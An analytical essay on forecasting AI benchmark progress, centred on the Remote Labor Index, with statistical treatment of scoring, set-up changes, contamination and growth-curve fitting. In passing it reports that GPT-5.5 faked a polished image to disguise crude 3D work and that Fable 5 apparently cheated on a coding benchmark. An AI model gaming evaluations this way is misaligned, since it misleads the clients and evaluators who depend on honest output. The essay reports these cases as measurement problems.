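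Graders can also score the same work against several pass marks. Fortune (2026) reported on an MIT study that rated AI work on a scale from 1 to 9. As of late 2025, models reached 7, or "minimally sufficient", on roughly 65% of tasks. The probability of reaching 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50% at any task length. If models tend to reach the lower mark first, the past rise in their success rate at that mark gives some idea of how quickly they might reach the higher one.

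### Pairwise ratings

A judge can also compare two agents' work on the same project and choose the better piece, even if neither is acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues published ratings based on such comparisons alongside the success rates on the Remote Labor Index. They used Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If agent A's rating is d points above agent B's, then:

probability that A wins = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

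The difference between two Elo ratings is the log odds of winning, scaled so that each doubling of the odds adds about 120 points. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 points to odds of ten to one.

Comparisons use information from every project, so they can detect much smaller improvements. Suppose a new agent's work is better than the old agent's on 144 of 240 projects, or 60%. If the two were equally good, the standard error would be 3.2 percentage points, so 60% is about three standard errors above the expected 50%. The rise from 6 to 10 successes on the index was only about one standard error.

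Elo ratings measure only relative quality. An agent whose files open correctly may beat one whose files are corrupt every time, even if no client would pay for either's work. Ratings can therefore climb for a long time before any of the work is good enough for a client to accept. Including professionals' work in the comparisons helps relate the ratings to a professional standard. If work judged at least as good as the professional's counts as a win, a success rate of 2.5% corresponds to a rating 636 points below the professional's, and a rate of 41.3% to one 61 points below. A forecaster can check whether comparisons between agents imply similar gaps. If they don't, a trend in the ratings is a poor guide to when clients will accept the work.

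Judges also disagree about taste. According to notes from the podcast Justified Posteriors, human judges on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, agreed on the better of two pieces only 70% of the time. If one piece is always truly better and every judge errs equally often, each judge must pick it 82% of the time. An agent whose work was always better would then win only 82% of its comparisons, a lead of about 260 Elo points, and further improvement would not raise its win rate. In practice, judges probably agree more often when the gap in quality is large, so the real limit is probably higher.

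The judges on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept a piece of work. Two people who each rejected 97.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time, so when almost all work is rejected, a high agreement rate is little evidence that the judges are reliable.

Pairwise ratings are also hard to combine with other data. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, includes only benchmarks scored between 0 and 1, so it cannot include Elo-style ratings.

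### The dispute over sudden jumps

In 2022, several research groups reported that language models had "emergent abilities". On some tasks, small models scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply once models passed a certain size. If such jumps are real, low scores are of little help in predicting later ones.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that all-or-nothing metrics can turn smooth improvement into an apparent jump, as in the 20-step example, and that the jump disappears under a continuous metric. They also argued that small tests can't distinguish a very low success rate from zero, so a larger test would show earlier progress.

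Hu and colleagues accepted the point about small tests but not the one about metrics. They argued that people who use a model care whether its answer is correct, and that a smoother metric does not explain why the rate of correct answers suddenly rises. Their method, PassUntil, keeps the original pass-or-fail standard. Using it, they found that success rates on a task of guessing films from emoji, a common example of a sudden jump, rose smoothly from tiny values and followed their scaling law.

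Other tasks did not follow the scaling law. On five of eight tasks that require a model to pick up unusual patterns from examples, performance improved faster and faster with model size, even on the scale of ln(−ln p), where the scaling law is a straight line. Hu and colleagues call this pattern "accelerated emergence". The curves for the other three tasks had gaps because the smallest models never succeeded on some questions, even with 100,000 attempts.

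They also proved that multi-step tasks cannot produce acceleration on the transformed scale if each step follows the scaling law. Early gains come from the steps that improve fastest, but the slowest steps eventually limit the whole task, so growth on that scale slows or at best stays constant. This is consistent with the 20-step table, where the percentage rises sharply while −ln p keeps halving. The two sides are partly describing different things, because a curve can jump in percentage points without accelerating on the transformed scale.

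Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task and that a stronger one takes over as the model grows. If so, a forecaster who fits a curve to the early scores is measuring a mechanism that will soon stop mattering. The evidence is thin because they used only 20 questions per task and fitted a curve with more adjustable parameters than the one it replaces. They call their own validation superficial.

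*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes work that predicts emergent abilities from simpler tasks on which smaller models already make progress. The survey reports that these abilities are harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable. This supports measuring partial progress on tasks that models still fail, while leaving some probability for an acceleration that the measurements do not show in advance.

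The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to about 16% in July 2026, which halved −ln p, where p is the score, from 3.69 to 1.85. About four months later, −ln p had halved again to 0.88, a score of about 41%. The second rise looks smaller on this scale than in percentage points, but −ln p still halved about twice as fast as before. Three scores cannot establish a trend, and the agents were not all tested under the same conditions, so better models may account for only part of the acceleration.

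## Putting scores from different dates into one series

A growth rate calculated from two scores measures improvement in the models only if the rest of the test stayed the same. The tasks in the Remote Labor Index seem not to have changed, since the three November 2026 scores match whole numbers of successes out of 240 (99, 51 and 50), as the earlier scores do. The pass mark has not changed either, but the agents' working conditions have changed a great deal.

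### Scaffold and budget

| | October 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Scale AI's computer-use scaffold, the open-source OpenHands, or the agent's own | Claude Code or Codex CLI (the developers' own coding agents), plus a tool for operating graphical programs |
| Time per project | One hour by default in the computer-use scaffold | Up to 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
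| Separate reviewing agent | No | Yes |

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues spent an average of $2.34 per deliverable, and every agent stopped before reaching the $30 limit, so raising the limit alone would have changed nothing. The reviewing agent lets a model use more of the budget. It opens the finished files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief, and the first agent then revises until the reviewer finds no more problems or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work. The review should also catch many of the corrupt files and missing pieces that were common in the first round.

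Fable 5 got three times the budget of the other models because it costs more per token, so it could produce less than three times as much text as they could. The Center set the limits high enough that most projects would finish within them. It has not yet studied how the scores depend on spending.

Fable 5's score may also include some work by another model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, when Fable 5's safeguards flagged a prompt in Claude Code, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Evaluators differed on whether to count such answers. The effect on this index is probably small, because tasks like logo design and floor plans should rarely trigger safeguards against cyberattacks.

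These changes are easy to miss. Scale AI's leaderboard lists Fable 5's score but still describes the $30 limit, and *AISN #76*, a July 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, called the trend in scores exponential without mentioning the new set-up.

### How much of the rise the new set-up could explain

The cleanest check would be to run an old model in the new set-up. The Center's published results include no model tested in both set-ups, so a forecaster can only look for limits on how much the change affected scores.

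Comparing a model with its successor gives an upper limit on the effect of the new set-up. GPT-5.2 had 6 successes under the earlier conditions and GPT-5.5 had 15 under the new ones, so the odds of success rose by a factor of 2.6. If GPT-5.5 is at least as good a model as GPT-5.2, the new set-up accounts for at most that factor. Over the same period, the odds for the best score rose by a factor of 7.3, from 6 successes to Fable 5's 38. On the log-odds scale, the new set-up could then explain up to about half of the rise, and better models and Fable 5's larger budget would have to explain the rest.

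This limit is weak. The counts are so small that the 95% interval for the factor of 2.6 runs from 1.0 to 6.8, and a factor of 6.8 would account for nearly the whole rise. The limit also depends on the assumption that a better set-up helps every model equally, but a strong model may benefit more from a reviewer's comments than a weak one.

The comparison within the summer round is more reliable. Fable 5 completed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 completed 20, with the same scaffold and the same kind of reviewer. Only the model and the budget are known to differ, so the scaffold is unlikely to explain why Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many.

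For the latest increase, from 15.8% to 41.3%, a forecaster needs to know the scaffold and budget used for the November score. The place to look for them is Anthropic's system card. Without these details, it is safer to treat the two scores as possibly coming from different tests.

### Changing the judge

Because human judging is expensive, the Center tried to replace it with an AI agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted the agent's threshold until it accepted about 3% of the work of four older models, close to the human judges' 3.3%. They then used the agent to judge two newer models.

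| Model | Human judges | Automated judge | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

The automated scores ranked the models nearly correctly but overstated their growth. From the older models to Opus 4.8, the human scores rose by a factor of 2.5 and the automated ones by about six. Newer models fail in ways that are harder to spot. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model would notice that it was crude. A judge calibrated on last year's failures can therefore score better-looking failures as successes. The Center kept human judges for the published scores, so this error did not affect the series.

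Human judging can drift too. Mazeika and colleagues asked evaluators to spend at most 20 minutes on each comparison, which was enough when most of the work had glaring errors. They expected evaluations to take longer and judges to agree less often as the work improved. In the first round they rechecked every success, but the Center does not mention such a check in its summer results. Wrongly accepted work distorts low scores most. If judges accept 1% of bad work, they add about 2.3 successes to a true count of six, but only 1.4 to a true count of 99.

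### Dates and unfinished runs

Each score has at least three dates: when the developer released the model, when the agent attempted the tasks, and when someone published the result. A question about a leaderboard depends on the publication date. The release date or the date of the attempt is better for measuring how fast models improve, as long as the forecaster uses the same kind of date throughout.

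The choice of date matters on this index because the delay before scores are published has shrunk. Manus did most of its work in June 2025, more than four months before its score appeared. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Import AI reported its score on 6 July. Fable 5.2's score came out on the day of its release. Using publication dates therefore makes about 17 months of progress look as if it took a little over 12.

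When a run is unfinished, the missing tasks could raise or lower the score. Fable 5's first score, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted the model on 12 June, three days after its release, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Depending on the results of the other 22, the full score could have been anywhere from 14.6% to 23.8%. According to 新智元, the Center said that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, which makes both extremes very unlikely. A partial score is more likely to mislead when the missing tasks are the longest or hardest ones.

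The Center for AI Safety later changed the figure from 16.1% to 15.8%, though a copy of its original text on the website Human Progress still has the old one. Regrading the same 218 deliverables could not have produced 15.8%, since 34 successes would be 15.6% and 35 would be 16.1%. Most likely the Center ran the 22 missing projects after Anthropic restored access on 1 July, and Fable 5 completed three of them, for a total of 38 out of 240. Neither the Center nor Scale AI confirms this on its results page. The difference of 0.3 points is much smaller than the sampling error, but Anthropic had strengthened the model's safeguards before restoring access, so the last 22 projects may have gone to a slightly different system.

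### The best score is a maximum

The best score among several agents is biased upward, and the bias grows with the number of agents. The record can therefore rise without any progress, just because testers added more agents.

Without the three summer models, Scale AI's leaderboard has twelve entries with between 2 and 10 successes each, an average of 5.5. If all twelve agents had the same true success rate of 2.3% (5.5 out of 240) and their results were independent, the best would average 9.5 successes. It would match or beat Opus 4.6's record of 10 successes 47% of the time. With six such agents, the best would average 8.6. The twelve scores also vary about as much as they would by chance, with a variance of 5.7 against an expected 5.4.

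The climb from 2.5% to 4.17% could be mostly due to luck and a longer list of agents. Two facts suggest that some of it was real. The top two scores belong to successive versions of Claude Opus, and the agents all faced the same projects, which probably makes the spread due to luck smaller than 5.4. Still, a curve fitted to those early records would mostly reflect noise.

Scale AI lists each agent's best result across scaffolds, so some entries are maximums. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-5 in two scaffolds and got 4 successes in one and 2 in the other. If the expected number of successes were three in each scaffold, the counts would often differ by that much by chance, and listing the higher one would add about one success on average.

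The bias from picking the top scorer is largest when many agents have similar scores. At launch, the six main agents differed less than luck alone would predict, so the best estimate of Manus's true rate is close to their average of 1.7%. In November, Fable 5.2 had 48 more successes than the next model, so its score has almost no such bias. Correcting for the bias lowers the first score but barely changes the last, which makes growth look faster.

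A forecaster can reduce the effect of luck by fitting the trend to all the scores, or to those of successive models from one developer, instead of to the records alone. To predict the published record, the forecaster then has to add an allowance for luck, because the future record will also be the highest score from a set of results.

### What the adjustments do to the growth rate

Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, gives a doubling time of roughly three months for the best score, and warns that the pace may not continue. The published scores and dates do give 3.1 months for the success rate. For the odds, they give 2.6 months, and the adjustments above change that figure considerably:

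| Adjustment | Growth in the odds | Period in months | Doubling time of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27× | 12.4 | 2.6 months |
| First score lowered to 1.7% | 40× | 12.4 | 2.3 months |
| First score dated to mid-June 2025 | 27× | 16.8 | 3.5 months |
| New set-up assumed to multiply the odds by 2.6 | 10.5× | 12.4 | 3.6 months |
| June date and new set-up together | 10.5× | 16.8 | 5.0 months |

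The set-up rows use the highest factor from the GPT comparison, so they are closer to a pessimistic case than to a best guess. Using the June date also slightly exaggerates the effect, because Fable 5.2 must have done its work some time before 9 November. Even so, a forecaster's choices before fitting any curve can double the estimated doubling time.

Which row to use depends on the question. Someone forecasting the published score should expect testers to keep improving their scaffolds, and has no reason to remove all the growth that comes from those improvements. But a one-time jump, such as the move from one hour to 24, may not happen again. Someone measuring how fast the models themselves are improving should remove as much of the set-up's effect as possible.

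### Tasks chosen because models fail them

Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of very hard academic questions, tested each submitted question on several leading models and rejected those the models could answer. This kind of filter makes the first scores low and the later growth steep.

Suppose a benchmark's designers start with 1,000 tasks and remove the 200 that model A completes. Model B, released at the same time, also completes 200, but 20 of them are tasks that A failed. B therefore scores 2.5% on the remaining 800 tasks. A year later, model C completes all 200 of the removed tasks and 100 of the others, so it scores 12.5%. The benchmark score rises fivefold from B to C, while the success rate on the original 1,000 tasks rises from 20% to 30%.

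Model A's first score would be zero if it always completed the same tasks. But results vary between runs, so even A will probably complete a few of the remaining tasks when someone tests it again. A forecaster should not count those completions as progress.

The Remote Labor Index has a milder form of this problem, because its designers left out only whole categories, such as content writing. The effect on growth could still be large. For example, if writing had made up a tenth of the index, and agents had completed half of the writing tasks in 2025 and 90% in 2026 (all invented figures), the best score would have risen from about 7% to 46%, a sixfold increase instead of 16.5-fold. The index itself can still be forecast, since every agent is tested on the same selection of work, but the exclusion is a good reason not to treat the index's growth rate as the growth rate of AI's ability to do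 freelance work.

### Training on the test, or on similar work

Later models may have seen the tasks or their answers in their training data, which researchers call contamination. The software security company Endor Labs flagged 38 cases of apparent cheating by Fable 5 on a coding benchmark and attributed 33 of them to memorized training data. Telling a model not to look up answers does not help if it has memorized them.

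Fresh tasks are a better check for contamination. Mercor compared scores on the public version of GDPval with scores on its own extension. The five models it lists scored 13 to 27 points lower on the extension. Fable 5 had the lowest of the five public scores, 78.6%, and the highest on the extension, 65.3%. Contamination could produce this pattern, but so could harder tasks or a different mix of tasks in the extension. To separate these explanations, Mercor would need to show that people find both sets equally difficult. Another way to detect contamination is to check whether a model scores much higher than expected from its general capability.

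The Remote Labor Index is fairly well protected against direct copying. Mazeika and colleagues published only ten projects, made sure none of the briefs could be found by searching, and blocked the websites that host some of the professionals' work. Since the scores apparently cover all 240 projects, a model that had memorized the ten public ones would gain at most 4.2 points, which is more than Manus's score but about a tenth of Fable 5.2's.

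Training on similar work is harder to rule out, because developers can buy briefs and finished projects from the same kinds of freelancers without seeing the test. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching to the SAT, a US college entrance exam. The resulting successes are real, and a forecaster who only wants to predict the index can count them, since developers will probably keep training this way. But the skill may not carry over to work that differs from the test, and outsiders don't know how much of the rise to 41.3% came from such training.

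## Choosing between exponential, logistic and other curves

An exponential curve multiplies the success rate by a constant factor in each equal period, while a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor. Starting from a best score of 2.5%, the two curves give nearly the same forecasts for the first two doublings and then diverge widely. A forecaster therefore has to choose between them before scores are high enough to distinguish them.

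### Two growth equations

Let p be the success rate and t the time in months. In exponential growth, the monthly gain is proportional to the score already reached:

dp/dt = kp

Dividing both sides by p gives d(ln p)/dt = k, so ln p rises in a straight line. From a starting score p₀:

p = p₀ × e^(kt)

The success rate doubles every ln 2/k months, without limit.

The logistic equation adds a factor for the share of tasks that agents still fail:

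dp/dt = kp(1 − p)

The derivative of the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is (dp/dt)/(p(1 − p)), which here equals k. So the log odds rise in a straight line:

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × e^(kt)

The logistic equation multiplies the exponential growth rate by 1 − p, where p is the score. At a score of 2.5%, the logistic curve therefore grows 2.5% more slowly than the exponential. At 10% it grows 10% more slowly, and at 50% it grows half as fast.

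In the table below, both curves start at 2.5% and have k = 0.173 per month, which doubles the success rate on the exponential and the odds of success on the logistic every four months. The last column is the gap between the curves divided by the standard error of a score on 240 tasks, calculated from the logistic curve's value.

| Months | Exponential | Logistic | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
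|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5% | 4.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 10% | 9% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 20% | 17% | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 40% | 29% | 10.9 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 80% | 45% | 34.9 | 10.9 |

The exponential passes 100% after 21.3 months, which is impossible. It can still forecast well over a short period, but it isn't suitable for predicting when scores will reach 80% or 90%.

For a question about dates, the forecaster needs the horizontal distance between the curves. The exponential reaches a score q after ln(q/p₀)/k months. The logistic needs the odds to rise from p₀/(1 − p₀) to q/(1 − q), which takes ln[q(1 − p₀)/(p₀(1 − q))]/k months. Subtracting the first from the second leaves:

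delay = ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − q))/k

If the current score is 2.5% and both curves have the same rate constant k, with a doubling time (ln 2/k) of four months, the exponential reaches 50% after 17.3 months and the logistic after 21.1. The delay is ln(0.975/0.5)/k, or 0.96 doubling times. At a target of 90%, it is 3.3 doubling times, or 13 months. The delay grows by one doubling time whenever a higher target halves the share of tasks still failed, as when the target rises from 50% to 75%.

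### When 240 tasks can separate the curves

A gap of two standard errors is a reasonable minimum for preferring one curve over the other. In this example, that gap appears after nearly 14 months, when the logistic curve is at about 22% and the exponential at 27%. A test the size of the Remote Labor Index can't distinguish the curves while scores are below roughly 20%. At eight months, when the scores are 9.3% and 10%, a benchmark would need about 7,000 tasks for the difference to equal two standard errors.

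Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the forecaster knows the starting score and the growth rate exactly. In practice the forecaster must estimate both from the same few scores. An exponential with a doubling time of 4.3 months instead of four stays within 0.4 percentage points of the logistic curve throughout the first year. After 16 months the exponential is at 33% and the logistic is at 29%, a gap of about 1.3 standard errors. After 20 months they are at 63% and 45%.

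The choice of curve has very little effect on a forecast that ends below 10%, but a large effect on one that ends at 50%. Choosing between curves requires evidence other than the low scores.

### Task difficulty and the shape of the curve

The spread of task difficulty can help in choosing a curve. Suppose an agent completes every task whose difficulty is below its capability. Its success rate is then the share of tasks below that level. If capability rises at a steady pace, the success rate follows the cumulative distribution of difficulty, rising steeply where many tasks have similar difficulty and staying flat where there is a gap.

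*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a smooth version of this idea to compare models across benchmarks. It sets the score to σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the logistic function, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is larger when the tasks are closer together in difficulty. If C rises by g units a month, the log odds rise by αg. A benchmark with a narrower spread of difficulty therefore has a higher growth rate, even when the models improve at the same pace. However, the paper uses the logistic function as a simple approximation and does not measure how difficulty is distributed.

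Difficulty could just as well follow a normal distribution. The result is the probit curve, p = Φ(z₀ + ct), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 2.5% lies 1.96 standard deviations below the middle, so z₀ = −1.96. To match the logistic curve's starting growth, the forecaster divides that growth by the height of the normal density at −1.96:

c = kp₀(1 − p₀)/0.0584 = 0.00422/0.0584 = 0.0723 standard deviations a month

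The curve reaches 50% after 1.96/0.0723, or about 27 months, six months later than the logistic.

The logistic and probit (cumulative normal) curves look almost the same on a graph, yet their forecasts differ by a surprisingly large amount. A suitably stretched logistic curve stays within one percentage point of the probit curve at every level, but one point is 40% of a score of 2.5%, and a forecast from such low scores depends on relative growth. On the probit curve, the odds of success double every four months at the start but only every six months around 50%.

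If errors per step halve at regular intervals, the chain of steps described earlier roughly follows a third S-shaped curve, the Gompertz, which has a constant halving time for −ln p. Its distribution of difficulty has a long tail of very hard tasks. Here are all four curves from 2.5%, with the probit and Gompertz matched to the logistic's starting growth:

| Months needed to reach | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
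|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 8 | 12 | 17 | 21 |
| Logistic | 8 | 13 | 21 | 34 |
| Probit | 9 | 15 | 27 | 45 |
| Gompertz | 10 | 18 | 37 | 78 |

The way designers select tasks can produce other curves. If they remove every task that current models can do, they cut off the easy end of the difficulty distribution. The score then rises in something closer to a straight line, so each doubling takes longer than the one before.

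### Can past scores pick the right shape?

Even benchmarks that models have nearly completed give little help in choosing a curve. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted logistic, Gompertz and straight-line curves to the best scores to date on several such benchmarks. It compared the fits by AIC, which rewards closeness to the data and penalizes extra parameters; lower values are better. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the AIC was 25.9 for the logistic, 26.1 for the Gompertz and 27.0 for the straight line. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was 16.7 for the logistic, 16.8 for the Gompertz and a much worse 29.6 for the straight line.

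An AIC difference of 0.1 or 0.2 is negligible. The fits used only seven and eight scores, and each S-curve had four adjustable parameters. For the programming test HumanEval, the best fit was a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 104%.

Logistic and probit curves are hard to tell apart even with much more data than these benchmarks provide. Giles (2016), in *Choosing between logit and probit models*, describes tests that Chambers and Cox proposed in 1967 and notes that the tests need relatively large samples to have much power.

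One recent study, *EdgeBench* (2026), did have dense data. It tracked five models as they learned from their environment during 12-hour runs and averaged the results over 134 tasks. A logistic curve in the logarithm of time fitted better than the matching probit and Gompertz curves. This mildly supports the logistic family, but the curves describe learning over hours within a run, and progress across successive models from different developers may not follow the same pattern.

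The Remote Labor Index offers a small test of these curves. In early July 2026, a forecaster could have drawn each one through Manus's 2.5% and Claude Fable 5's 15.8%, using publication dates. For 9 November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, the exponential would have given 40%, the logistic 34%, the probit 30% and the Gompertz 27%.

The exponential forecast came closest, but the sampling errors are large. With sampling error in all three scores taken into account, the logistic forecast was 0.9 standard errors too low, the probit 1.6 and the Gompertz 2.4. Only the Gompertz looks doubtful, and that judgement assumes steady progress. If capability grew faster or the testing set-up improved over the summer, any of these three curves could have the right shape but the wrong growth rate. The exponential cannot hold beyond March 2027, when it would pass 100%.

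A better test is how well each curve predicts scores it was not fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the early part of each of four capability series, measured the errors on later results, and repeated this after adding each new observation. This matches the forecaster's situation and penalizes flexible curves that fit noise. But it needs at least four or five points before the first forecast, and the index had fewer than that in its first year if only records are counted. Even with the longer series, several curves often did about equally well.

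The logistic is the most sensible default for a target above 20%. It stays below the upper limit, needs only two parameters, and lies between the exponential and the slower S-curves. The other curves belong in the forecast as alternatives, since the data cannot rule out most of them.

### Why early scores do not reveal the ceiling

So far every S-curve has had a ceiling of 100%. With a ceiling L, the logistic equation becomes:

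dp/dt = kp(1 − p/L)

The quantity that grows by a constant factor is now p/(L − p), and growth is fastest at L/2, the curve's turning point.

Suppose one benchmark has a ceiling of 100% and another a ceiling of 50%, perhaps because half of its tasks are impossible. Scores on both start at 2.5% and initially grow at the same rate. After eight months they are 9.3% and 9.0%. After 12 months they are 17% and 15%, still less than one standard error apart on 240 tasks. After 20 months they are 45% and 32%. A forecaster therefore can't tell the ceilings apart from the scores alone until most of the useful forecasting period has passed.

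*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why early data leave an S-curve's ceiling uncertain. Early growth depends almost entirely on the growth rate k, because the damping factor 1 − p/L is close to 1 when the score p is far below the ceiling L. Estimating the ceiling and the turning point depends on how that factor behaves later. With perfect measurements, three scores would determine all three parameters of a logistic curve, but with a little noise, a wide range of ceilings fits the early scores about equally well.

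Even perfect measurements of low scores would not reveal the ceiling if the curve might not be logistic. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of growth that is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and slows only after that. Two such curves with ceilings of 50% and 100% could be identical until the score passed 25%, so no amount of data from below that point could tell them apart.

In one epidemic model with two groups of people, very different assumptions about the groups produce the same case counts for 18 days and different counts after that. Something similar could happen on the Remote Labor Index. The early successes came largely from audio and image projects, and how quickly agents mastered those may be a poor guide to how quickly they will master architecture or game development.

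Fitting software can return a ceiling even when the data don't determine it well. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook simulated 16 noisy observations of a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1. His software found no solution when the observations stopped at 12% or 50% of the ceiling. The estimated ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70 when the observations reached 88% of the true ceiling, and from 0.90 to 1.18 when they reached 95%. His noise was larger than the sampling error on 240 tasks, especially near the floor, but he also had far more observations than the index has records.

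### Fitted ceilings are usually too low

The errors are asymmetric around the true value. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) ran 10,000 simulations at each stage of growth, each with 50 observations and a small amount of noise on the log-odds scale. He then fitted the ceiling, growth rate and turning point together.

When the observations ended at 5% of the true ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was 0.4 times the true one, and three quarters of the fitted ceilings were below 0.55 times the true one. The fitted turning point was also too early, at a median of seven periods ahead instead of ten. The bias lasted until the observations covered 30% to 40% of the curve, and it also appeared with other kinds of noise and with Gompertz curves. The fitted growth rate was nearly unbiased throughout.

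Those fits used the log-odds scale, which matched the way he had generated the noise. Nonlinear least squares on the raw scores gave a less biased median estimate, 0.7 times the true ceiling, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true value.

If a benchmark's true ceiling is 100%, a typical log-odds fit made when the best score is 5% would put the ceiling at about 40%. Fits to the index would probably be less accurate than those in Wagenvoort's simulations, which used 50 observations and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in log odds. The sampling error of six successes in 240 is about 0.41 on the same scale.

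Modis (2007) describes the same bias in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*. He writes that every fitting program tends toward a low ceiling, and that noisy data make this worse. His remedy is to fit the curve several times with different weights on the observations and keep the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. His rule is that if the data cover half of the curve and each point has an error of about 10%, the ceiling is uncertain by 20% at 95% confidence. The index's standard error alone is about 40% of the score for October 2025, with six successes, and about 8% for November 2026, with 99.

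Sandberg and colleagues point out that a logistic curve fitted before its turning point tends to have a ceiling near twice the current level, because the fit places the turning point close to the present. They therefore suggest treating such a ceiling as a lower bound. In July 2026, twice the best score on the index was about 32%. Four months later, Fable 5.2 scored nearly ten points above that.

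Forecasters can keep predicting a peak too early for decades. Since the geologist M. King Hubbert's 1956 forecast, papers have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production, which has kept rising. In AI, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) estimated that the length of tasks models can complete reached a turning point in June 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model's score overtook that estimate.

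### How long it took to rule out exponential growth in epidemics

Epidemiologists choose between the same curves with much better data, since they get a new count every day. Their experience gives some idea of how much evidence the choice requires.

Shanafelt, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*, went back to the daily reports of newly infected farms. They used a growth equation with an adjustable exponent:

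dC/dt = rCᵐ

Here C is the cumulative number of infected farms and r sets the speed. If m = 1, growth is exponential. If m is below 1, the relative growth rate falls as the epidemic gets larger.

With 10 to 15 days of reports, the 95% confidence interval for m ran from about 0.5 to 1.0, so exponential growth (m = 1) was still possible. With 20 to 30 days, the estimate settled near 0.6 and the interval lay well below 1. The data thus ruled out exponential growth about two to three weeks before the epidemic peaked on day 43, a more encouraging result than the simulations of ceilings gave. But the authorities had begun to ban livestock movements around day 16, and the bans probably caused part of the slowdown. Ten-day forecasts from the exponential model got progressively worse as the epidemic went on.

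Even a slight departure from exponential growth can cause large forecast errors. In *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, Chowell and Viboud (2016) simulated epidemics with m = 0.96, where m = 1 is exponential growth, and fitted an exponential to the first 15 days. The forecasts diverged from the simulated epidemics within the next 15 days. Solving the growth equation with their parameters shows that an exponential drawn through the totals on days 0 and 15 overshoots the total on day 30 by a factor of 2.6.

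Predicting the turning point is harder still. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. Using data up to 29 March 2020, when the curve was already bending, they found only a 26% probability that the lockdown would make the epidemic peak. In the other 74% of cases, growth slowed for a while and then continued exponentially at a lower rate. Active cases did peak around 18 April, after the government had tightened the lockdown. The range of outcomes was still wide when the researchers replaced the Spanish data with complete, noise-free data from their own model.

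Studies of other outbreaks could identify turning points only after they had passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* found that turning points in Toronto's SARS outbreak became detectable five to ten days after they occurred. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final size of Brazil's Zika outbreak stabilized once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

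One quarter of slower progress on a benchmark is weak evidence that scores are leveling off. It could also mean that growth has changed to a lower rate, or that no developer released a strong model that quarter. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, gains start to shrink only after 50%, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index is still below that.

### What changes when the ceiling is known

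A benchmark has one great advantage over an epidemic or an oil field, which is that its score cannot exceed 100%. If the true ceiling is close to that, the forecaster should fix it there instead of estimating it. The logistic curve then has only two unknowns, a starting level and a growth rate, and both come from a straight line through the log odds. In Wagenvoort's analysis, this also removes the bias, because the estimates of the growth rate and turning point are approximately unbiased once the ceiling is right. (In later chapters he draws on the growth of 120 past technologies to build forecasts.)

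Fixing a curve's ceiling doesn't determine its shape or how fast scores will rise. Logistic and probit curves are steepest at half the ceiling, but the Gompertz curve is steepest at 37% of it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that when the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 72%, some forecasters argued that progress was on the steep part of an S-curve that would saturate near 90%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the result was 81%.

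Professionals completed every project in the Remote Labor Index, so the ceiling is probably only somewhat below 100%, and fixing it near 100% is reasonable.

### Faulty tasks

On other benchmarks, faulty tasks can considerably lower the ceiling, which is the highest attainable score. Stanford University (2025) describes a question whose correct answer was "$5" and whose grading program rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". A model that gives the right answer in another format can fail such a task every time. If grading always rejects correct work on a share f of the tasks, the ceiling is 1 − f.

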